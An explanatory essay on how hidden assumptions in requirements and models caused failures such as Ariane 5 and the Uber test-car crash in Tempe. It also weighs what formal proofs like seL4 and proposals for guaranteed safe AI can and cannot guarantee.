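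The fault would have shown up in simulated landings that combined a bank, excess speed, a tailwind and standing water. The report does not describe how Airbus tested the logic, so why nobody caught the problem can only be inferred. One clue is that the airline's manual treated these conditions separately. It allowed crews to add 20 knots for windshear but gave no method for calculating the longer landing distance, and its tables stopped at a tailwind of 10 knots. Testing every combination would also take many landings, since five values for each of four conditions already make 625. But pilots routinely land on one side's wheels first in a crosswind, and a pilot who read the conditions for deploying the spoilers might well have asked about that case.

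### Ariane 5 and the software that had always worked

The inertial reference system on Ariane 5 had a better record than either of these designs, because almost the same software had flown successfully on Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reported within seven weeks.

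The inertial reference system uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Before launch, part of its software aligns the instruments, which requires the rocket to stand still. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the alignment program nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Engineers had added this feature more than ten years earlier, for countdowns that stopped in the last few seconds. Without it, the launch team would have had to repeat an alignment that took at least 45 minutes and might have missed a short launch window. They used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

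The program calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which has a much smaller range, from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias could not reach that limit within the 40 seconds, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. If the bias grew in proportion, a value of 6,554 on Ariane 4, a fifth of the limit, would become too large to convert on Ariane 5. Ariane 4's engineers could reasonably have considered a fivefold margin generous.

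The programmers knew that such conversions could fail, but every check used some of the computer's capacity, and they aimed to use no more than 80 percent of it. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Lions found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning, and no justification for the decision in the source code, where an outside reviewer might have noticed it.

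When the conversion failed, the software followed its *fallback*, the action a system takes when it meets a condition it cannot handle. The specification required the computer to report the fault, save a record of it and shut down. This is sensible if a component has broken, because a second unit can take over. Ariane 5's second unit had identical hardware and software and had received the same flight data, so it had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

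Duplication helps when failures are independent. For example, if each unit broke down on one flight in a thousand for unrelated reasons, both would break down on about one in a million. But a trajectory that always makes the software fail will make both copies fail, and a third copy would add no protection. The Strategic Air Command's duplicate telephone lines had the same weakness in 1961 because they all passed through one point.

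The failed unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart. The inertial units had stopped because of a value from a program that served no purpose after lift-off. Lions judged that they could instead have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

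A ground test could have revealed the problem. Engineers could have mounted the unit on a turntable, fed it artificial accelerometer signals that matched Ariane 5's planned flight, and run the countdown. The supplier did not do this because the unit's specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave out. The partners therefore had the relevant knowledge, as the Thule radar's designers probably did, but decided not to apply it to this component.

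The full flight simulations were another chance to find the fault. The project originally planned to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software that imitated their output. Its engineers argued that the units had already passed their own tests, that artificial signals would not be precise enough to check the navigation, that real equipment could not simulate failures, and that the timing was hard to match. Lions accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong, because the simulations were also supposed to show that the whole system worked together. A less precise test with the real software would have been more useful. After the accident, investigators ran that software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

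### Are requirements usually to blame?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies software safety, regards accidents like Ariane's as typical. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she writes that control software involved in an accident has usually met its requirements, and the requirements were wrong. She went further in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" (quoted by the blogger egdaylight).

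One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, as instructed, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component worked as specified, but the requirements did not state that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor.

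Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in an approach she calls STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). A controller, whether a person or a computer, needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Accidents happen when nothing enforces a constraint needed for safety, often because the controller's model no longer matches the process. In one of her examples, a computer keeps the pilots from braking because its model shows the aircraft as still in flight. Managers and regulators are controllers too, so an investigator should ask what they knew and which constraints they failed to impose.

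She developed this approach because she thinks the usual method, tracing a chain of events back to a cause, lets investigators stop wherever they find someone to blame. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali in Colombia typed "R" to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The navigation computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. An investigator could use these same events to blame the pilots for not checking, the chart for using a different code from the computer, the airline for its training, or the lack of an international standard.

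Ariane 5 supports her claim best. The supplier built what the specification required, including the shutdown, and Lions attributes the loss to errors of specification and design. A programmer could have added the missing check, but seeing that it was necessary took knowledge of the new trajectory, which neither the program nor its specification provided. The accident also supports Leveson's warning that backups offer little protection against software errors and can add new ones. She cites a NASA experimental aircraft on which every software problem found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions of its control software.

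At Warsaw, too, the software did what its designers intended, and they could have found the flaw only by studying how aircraft land. But the requirement was less clearly wrong, since it also protected against spoilers opening in flight, and the official report put the crew's decisions first. Leveson would object to stopping at those decisions, and would also ask why the tower's wind data were late and why the manual allowed extra speed without giving the extra landing distance. The Main Commission reported both facts, so her approach would change the emphasis more than the findings.

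Patriot is the hardest case for her. GAO's account fits the claim well, because nobody had required the system to run for 100 hours. On Skeel's account, however, programmers made an ordinary coding error by leaving out some calls to a subroutine. A careful reader of the code could have found the inconsistency without knowing anything about Scuds or the Gulf War. But the error was harmless in runs of a few hours, so it caused the accident only in combination with the false assumption about running time. Fixing either one would have kept the range gate in the right place.

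Leveson's claim can be tested only if "requirements" is defined narrowly. Otherwise, after any coding error, someone can say that the requirements should have ruled it out. In Patriot's case, for instance, they could say the requirements should have demanded that the program convert all times in the same way. One reasonable rule is to count an error as a coding error if a programmer could have found it from the program and its specification alone. By that rule, Ariane 5 and Warsaw support her claim, and Patriot supports it only in part.

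Three accidents known for their hidden assumptions cannot show that virtually all software accidents involve them. Leveson's 2004 paper relies on cases, mostly from aerospace, rather than a count of accidents in general. Specialists do seem to share her view. She had criticised a National Academies report, and its editors, replying to the 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, said that she had misrepresented the report and that it supported her arguments.

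## Programs proved correct and the faults that remained

If wrong requirements cause most software accidents, as Leveson claims, then proving that programs meet their requirements should leave most of the danger in place. Smith predicted much the same in 1985, but he had little to test this on, because researchers had proved only very small programs correct. They have since proved much larger ones, including the core of an operating system and several programs that keep data consistent across many computers. People have now used these programs for years or deliberately attacked them, so researchers can count and locate their faults.

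### A message that would never appear

Some computer scientists doubted that real software could be proved correct. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people find new proofs or use the theorem, all of which helps expose errors. The paper argues that proofs about programs don't get this scrutiny because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. It imagines a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that this message would never appear for real software.

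Their other objections would hold even if proofs were short. People know only informally what they want from a program, so turning those wishes into a formal specification takes an informal step that no proof covers. Specifications for working systems are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 rates of pay, including separate rates for uphill and downhill. Confidence can also do harm, because designers who believe that a program cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

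Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a book of computing classics, a colleague of Lewis's complained of its "polemical overreach". The complaint is fair about the message, because the message has since appeared for some demanding programs.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known of these is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs out of each other's memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, reported a proof covering 8,700 lines of the programming language C. Its central theorem has this form:

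If the assumptions hold, then B(code) ⊆ B(specification).

Here B(X) stands for every behaviour that X allows, so the theorem means that the code never does anything the specification forbids. The theorem covers every possible sequence of requests, whereas testing covers only the sequences tried. Further proofs show that the specification has certain security properties, for instance that a program cannot change data without authorisation. The code has these properties too, because it does only what the specification allows.

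People wrote most of the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. This answers much of the 1979 objection about unreadable proofs. A user of seL4 doesn't need to read the proof, only the theorem and its assumptions, which are listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Subject | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines for ARM processors, written in the processor's own instructions, are correct |
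| Hardware | The chips work as described, nobody has tampered with them, and they run within their operating conditions |
| Memory caches and address tables | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not affect the kernel's behaviour |
| Starting up | About 1,200 lines of code have loaded the kernel properly |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of memory to be safe |
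| Other devices | No device that writes directly to memory overwrites the kernel |
| Leaks of information | The model of the hardware includes every route by which a secret could escape |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes and the model does not include timing. They therefore claim confidentiality only against leaks through the routes that the model includes.

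What the proof covers also depends on how a user sets up the kernel. The choice of processor and other options determines which source files go into the finished program, and some of those files have no proof. For example, *Which code is verified?*, a post on the project's forum, says that the proof covered the files for the kernel's basic objects but not the code for one family of Intel processors. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned other users and developers that inappropriate claims about the proof "could have serious consequences in real systems".

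The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a case in which the verified code departs from its specification since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware. They also found defects in versions that the proof does not cover, such as those for several processor cores. The project is reporting on itself, though it has little reason to invent defects in its own product. Its developers still test the verified code to check whether the specification describes what they wanted.

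Ariane 5 illustrates why writing assumptions down is useful in itself. A proof like seL4's rules out arithmetic errors, so a proof of Ariane 4's software would have had to show that the horizontal bias always fits into 16 bits. That would have required assuming a limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The proof would have been valid for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. However, the engineers who reused the software could have found the limit in the proof's list of assumptions and compared it with the new trajectory.

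### Sixteen faults outside the protocols

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for the same pattern in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which others had built. Each prototype runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even when messages are lost or machines crash. To do this, the computers follow a protocol, a set of rules about which computer sends what and when. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly, and each system came with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

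The researchers read the code and specifications, and wrote a tool that made the network and the disk misbehave in ways the operating system permits. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for faults known from unverified systems. They searched for more than eight months, paying particular attention to the protocols.

| Location | Faults found |
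|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 |
| Code connecting the proved program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications and the checks derived from them | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

One of the eleven connection faults broke the property proved for Chapar, that nobody should see an effect without its cause. Chapar's servers exchanged updates by a method that could deliver a message twice, but the protocol assumed a reliable network. In the researchers' test, one client stored the value "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered the first update again, and the server reapplied it. A third client now saw "Reply" but found "NA" where the request should have been.

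Other faults involved the disk or memory. Every 1,000 operations, Verdi saved a fresh copy of its data, but it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash at that moment destroyed both. Verdi also crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from proved code ran out of memory. The proof did not cover memory use. Like Patriot's clock, the function failed when it was used for longer or more heavily than its makers had expected.

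The two faults in specifications were less obvious. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so a server should recognise the repeat and carry out the request only once. Otherwise "add 1" might add 2. IronFleet's program did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. When the researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers confirmed the omission but said they knew about it and had never considered this guarantee part of what they were proving. A verifier cannot settle a disagreement about what a specification was meant to cover. The fault in Chapar was a check in an example program that repeated a condition the program had just tested, so the check could not fail.

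In IronFleet's tools, the researchers found a verifier that wrongly reported success, a possibility the 1979 paper had set aside for the sake of argument. One component stopped reading the prover's output after the first message, so it missed a later one showing that the prover had crashed. It then passed any program, even one containing a plainly false statement. The prover crashed because the package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

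For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 faults, 12 were in protocols, and each system had at least one of these. They cautioned against comparing totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the useful comparison is between techniques given the same resources. The study does not allow that comparison, but its eight-month search found no protocol faults in the verified systems, which is still good evidence that the proofs worked on what they covered.

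Smith was therefore right about where faults would remain, but the results are less gloomy than his conclusion because the faults lay in a small area. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, and a testing kit aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 faults. Several of the false assumptions also concerned facts that any network programmer could have supplied, such as that messages can arrive twice. As with the moon at Thule, the knowledge existed but had not been applied to the system. One false assumption was harder to foresee because it involved undocumented behaviour in a standard library function. When a message was too large to send, the function kept the first part and could attach it to the next message.

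Ladkin replied to Smith that he would certainly sleep more easily if critical systems were all proved correct. He suggested expressing such results as conditionals, for example that if the operators do their part as specified, the system will behave in a certain way. Ensuring that the operators do so may be difficult, but he did not regard that as a problem of logic. He and Smith disagree more about how reassuring a proof is than about what it establishes. The seL4 developers take a view similar to Ladkin's when they discuss hardware. They expect that researchers could in time prove the start-up code and the assembly code too, but that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and must be checked by other means.

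### Reliable software without proof

Tony Hoare, whose work in 1969 helped to found program verification, came close to the view that proofs matter little because ordinary methods already make software safe enough. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he conceded that incorrect programs had turned out to be a far less serious problem than predicted. He cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, in which software errors explained only about ten. Around the same time, according to a column in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that "the world just does not suffer significantly" from the problems his research was meant to solve.

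Hoare's figure of ten depends on what counts as a software error. If he had included the 28 soldiers killed at Dhahran, where the Patriot computer miscalculated the time, his total would have been nearly four times as high. Leveson would expect thousands of deaths that involve computers but not programming errors, though a count of this kind cannot show that wrong requirements caused them.

Hoare credited the good record to ordinary engineering. Managers had learned to review designs early, testers tried to make programs fail, and programmers corrected faults in products already in use. He thought effort was most useful at the start of a project, when engineers study what customers need from the product and the surroundings in which they will use it. Mathematics helped mainly by giving reviewers clearer concepts.

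He was puzzled that fixing faults one at a time should work at all, since nobody gets rid of mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite. He suggested that there might be two kinds of fault, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever does. Programmers remove the vicious ones and live comfortably with the rest. But whether a fault is vicious or gentle depends on how people use the program. Patriot's clock error was gentle in Europe and became vicious in the Gulf. Long experience is good evidence for a program only while its operating conditions stay roughly the same. Proofs are most useful for conditions that rarely occur in testing but that somebody has thought to include in the model.

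### Cheaper proofs and the specifications they need

The practical obstacle to proving programs correct has been the amount of work. According to the blog microkerneldude, the hand-written part of the seL4 proof is 165,000 lines long, or about 19 for every line of C. The whole effort took 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the kernel itself and most of the rest on groundwork that other projects can reuse. Few companies would put that much work into a program they expect to change soon.

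The language models behind chatbots can now do some of this work. Proofs suit them unusually well because a checker such as Isabelle rejects any wrong step, so a model that makes many mistakes can try again. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research for the British government, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team to develop the machine learning the programme needed, because its staff had looked at how the last four or five leading models performed on long software tasks and concluded that many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without public money. This was a forecast, but ARIA made it after planning to spend heavily on developing those capabilities.

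A checker gives no such protection against a bad specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. Proofs that are easy to produce could even make matters worse. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that agreement between a program and its specification is informative only if people arrived at the two independently. They were thinking of programmers who adjust each to fit the other during development. If a language model writes the code, the specification and the proof from one request, the code and the specification may contain the same misinterpretation of that request, much as Ariane's duplicate units shared a fault. The proof will then confirm that the code matches a mistaken specification.

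Fonseca and colleagues tried two ways of testing a specification, both of which work regardless of who or what wrote it. The first is to damage the program on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. Their tool made random changes, such as deleting a statement, to three functions in IronFleet. It took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third to produce a program that passed but no longer recognized repeated requests. The second way is to use a prover to find out what else the specification would allow. They proved that IronFleet's specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single "add 1".

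The same question would have exposed the flaw in the first version of Smith's factoring program. If asked which answers the specification allows for 14, a prover could have listed 1 × 14 along with 2 × 7, and the programmer would have seen at once that she had left something out. Someone still has to recognize which answers are unwanted. Neither test helps much with a condition missing from both the program and the specification. Deleting lines would not have revealed the tractor in the intersection, because no line concerned slow vehicles.

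### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. With π for the system's plan, W for the world model and S for the specification, a guarantee might read:

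the probability, according to W, that π violates S is at most ε,

where ε is a small number that people have agreed to tolerate.

This improves on seL4's arrangement because the theorem explicitly includes the surroundings, instead of leaving them in a separate list of assumptions. But W may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want W to include uncertainty about its own accuracy, even where nobody can express that uncertainty as a single probability. One way is to replace W with a set of possible models and require the guarantee to hold in every one.

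Suppose the designers of the traffic light that failed to allow for a tractor now include every speed from 2 to 20 metres a second in their model. The intersection is 20 metres across, so the verifier will reject any plan with less than 10 seconds of red in all directions, and the tractor, which needs 8, will get across. The model still excludes a vehicle that breaks down halfway. If the designers include it by lowering the minimum speed to zero, no period of red will be long enough, and the verifier will reject every plan.

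The main trouble with the proposal is that guarantees based on a narrow set of models may not hold in the world, and widening the set enough to fix this leaves no guarantees that permit useful action. In this case the designers can avoid the problem by fitting a sensor inside the intersection, which changes the machine and not the proof. They can also have the controller compare events with the model and switch to a fallback when the two differ. This works only if the controller detects the difference in time and the fallback is safe, which Ariane 5's was not.

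Verifying an AI system is also a much larger task than verifying seL4. A kernel interacts with chips and other software whose makers publish descriptions of them, and seL4's developers still found defects in their assumptions about hardware. An AI system that ran a hospital ward would need a model of patients and staff, and a mathematical statement of what counts as harming them. McCarthy's objection to using probabilities for sea monsters also applies, because a set of models can include only possibilities that a person has thought of or a program has generated.

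Defenders can reply that every AI system acts on some model of the world, and that people can at least read, criticise and correct an explicit one. They can also start with narrow, well-measured tasks. This reply is good for an electricity grid, where engineers already rely on mathematical models of how the equipment behaves, but weaker for an assistant that talks to the public about anything.

ARIA's programme was the largest practical commitment to the idea described here, but it has abandoned its machine-learning phase, which the funding call had scheduled from early 2026 to the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now building a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and intends to demonstrate them in cybersecurity. David Dalrymple, its founder, is now technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. Ammann writes in the revised thesis,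 *Safeguarded AI*, that the original programme of early 2024 was meant to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical work.

Cybersecurity is an easier place to start, because much of what the specification must describe is software. ARIA left the contracts for the programme's first technical area unchanged. That area's original plan included AI assistants that help people write and review world models and safety specifications, so describing the world is part of the work that ARIA did not expect to happen by itself. New applicants can submit proposals for quarterly review, but ARIA expects to fund only a few and may fund none in a given round.

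## The Uber test car and the pedestrian outside a crosswalk (2018)

A driverless car has to model other people as well as the road, because it must predict where they will be in a few seconds. Its software continually updates this model from sensor readings, using types of object and expected movements that engineers chose beforehand. On 18 March 2018, a test car's software detected a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

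The woman, Elaine Herzberg, was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at about ten in the evening. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

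### Types, goals and discarded positions

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. When these sensors detected an object, the software calculated its speed and direction and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its type and its tracking history, the positions where it had already been detected.

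An object's type determined its goal. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which gives factual findings from the same investigation, the software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that such a pedestrian would cross only from her observed movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

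The software could therefore use an object's tracking history to predict its path when the object had no assigned goal, but it discarded that history whenever it reclassified the object. The car's records show that it reclassified Herzberg several times.

| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
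| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software misclassified Herzberg and so assigned her the wrong goals. When it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have contradicted those goals. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

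The report's dimensions allow a rough check of whether Herzberg's positions were enough to predict the collision. The radar first detected her about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median. Over the next 1.7 seconds she walked another 3 metres, so by 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from the kerb. At that pace she would cover another 7 metres before impact and end up about 13 metres from the kerb, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. Software that ignored how she was classified and continued her movement in a straight line would have predicted the collision.

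That prediction would have come early enough for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. From 45 miles an hour, a car braking within these limits needs 1.4 seconds to reach full force and about 42 metres to stop. The car was that far from Herzberg about 2.2 seconds before impact. By this estimate, the car could have stopped in time if the software had made a correct prediction within 3.4 seconds of first detecting her.

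KPBS (2019) reported that the car "did not recognize her as a jaywalking pedestrian", which combines two failures. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about how these failures are related. In one passage it attributes the misclassification to her being away from a crosswalk, while in its analysis it says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would jaywalk. On either account, classifying her correctly would have helped only if the software had kept that classification long enough to determine which way she was moving.

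### A condition inside the permitted domain

Uber's operational design domain for its tests in Tempe allowed the cars to drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, on urban and rural roads but not highways, and not in heavy rain or snow. The road was dry, the street lights were on and the car was on a mapped route, so the crash happened within the domain. Like the toaster inside Smith's refrigerator, a pedestrian crossing between junctions violated none of the listed conditions.

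Uber could easily have foreseen a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber even used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but it had left jaywalking out of its software. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that more than 70 percent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections. The median beside the crash site also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs told people to use the crosswalk.

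### One second without braking

By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and could not stop in time within its braking limits. The software classed such situations as emergencies and delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began.

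Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms. A system in development will sometimes detect a hazard that isn't there, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in the previous 18 months, though the report does not link these to false alarms.

After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe. These rules left little chance of automatic braking in a real emergency. An emergency was by definition a situation that the car could not resolve within the limits, and after the one-second delay the car would be even closer to the hazard. Braking within the limits could then prevent a collision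 only if the hazard had moved or the software had misjudged it.

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car had slowed from 43 to 39 miles an hour, mostly because it was preparing for a right turn.

The delay may have made less difference than the braking limits. Even if the software had started braking at once, the force would still have been building up when the car reached Herzberg. A rough calculation puts the impact speed in that case at about 35 miles an hour. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the speed to about 23. Both figures ignore lag in the brakes. The NTSB accepted that the delay might be reasonable on technical grounds, but criticised Uber for combining it with a rule against braking that could only soften an impact.

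The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

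Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had good reasons not to run two conflicting systems at once, but it had replaced the factory system with one that braked less readily.

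### The attentive operator

Uber could accept such limited braking because it relied on the operator in the driver's seat, whom the NTSB's factual report calls the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. This fallback depended on a second simplified model, in which the operator watched the road with hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, noticed what the software missed, and acted without waiting for an alarm.

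An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. In a later test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague standing at the edge of the road from 194 metres away. Allowing for a bend in the road, investigators estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

The actual operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. She therefore took about a second to react after looking up, as long as the whole delay Uber had built in for operators to take over.

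The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. It attributed her distraction to *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because she set up the phone before the car left the garage, so her attention did not simply drift during the drive. Landsberg thought she had learned from the earlier successful trips that watching was unnecessary.

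If complacency works this way, the software and its human fallback are not independent, just as Ariane 5's duplicate units were not. Each trip without trouble makes a software failure seem less likely, but it also makes the operator less likely to catch one. The same problem can affect people who supervise cars remotely.

Uber had evidence that its model of the operator was wrong. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, then retrained half and dismissed the rest. It found them by reviewing recordings from cameras inside the cars, but it did this infrequently and usually only after somebody reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash.

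About five months earlier, Uber had also removed a second person from its cars, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Once a tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car affiliate, used two people. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator increased the driver's workload and took away someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

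### Who chooses the categories?

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had criticised machines that depend on ready-made categories. He described a typical problem for an AI program, in which a hungry person has a chair and needs to reach some bananas. Researchers described the scene to the program using a few concepts, such as person, chair and bananas, instead of showing it a photograph. They also supplied the fact that a person can stand on a chair. The program only had to search for the right sequence of steps. Brooks argued that the researchers had already done the hard part, which was working out which features of the scene mattered.

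He gave a similar warning about robots tested in simplified surroundings. If one part of a robot relies on a simplification, other parts that use its output may also depend on that simplification. Engineers who move the robot into an ordinary room may have to redesign all of it. In Uber's software, the part that predicted paths relied on the classifier to assign a suitable type that stayed the same. A person walking beside a bicycle did not fit neatly into any of the four types, and each time the classification changed, the prediction restarted from scratch.

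Brooks preferred to build robots from layers of simple behaviours that respond directly to sensor input, with no central model of the world. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), illustrates this approach with examples including an insect-like robot whose "Stop Short" module overrides its other behaviours when something looms in front of it. Volvo's emergency braking did a similar job, although it also had to identify pedestrians. Uber's software instead spent a second on further checks when a collision was imminent.

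Kirsh accepts that a machine can do a surprising amount without concepts, but argues that they are necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control, and make others easier to compute. Concepts allow a creature to recognise, for example, that it has met the person in front of it before. This argument fits the Tempe crash better than a simple rejection of categories would, because Uber's software had categories for types of object but could not treat Herzberg as the same individual when it reclassified her.

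A planner also needs categories for things that have not yet moved, even though Brooks was right that the choice of categories can hide the hardest part of the problem. A child standing at the kerb and a litter bin have the same tracking history, since both have stayed still. Without categories, a car would have no reason to slow down for the child until the child stepped into the road.

### The changes and the re-run

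When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions after changing its type, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Volvo's braking system now stayed on, because Uber had changed the frequency of its own radar and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority. Each car again carried two people, and a camera set off a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

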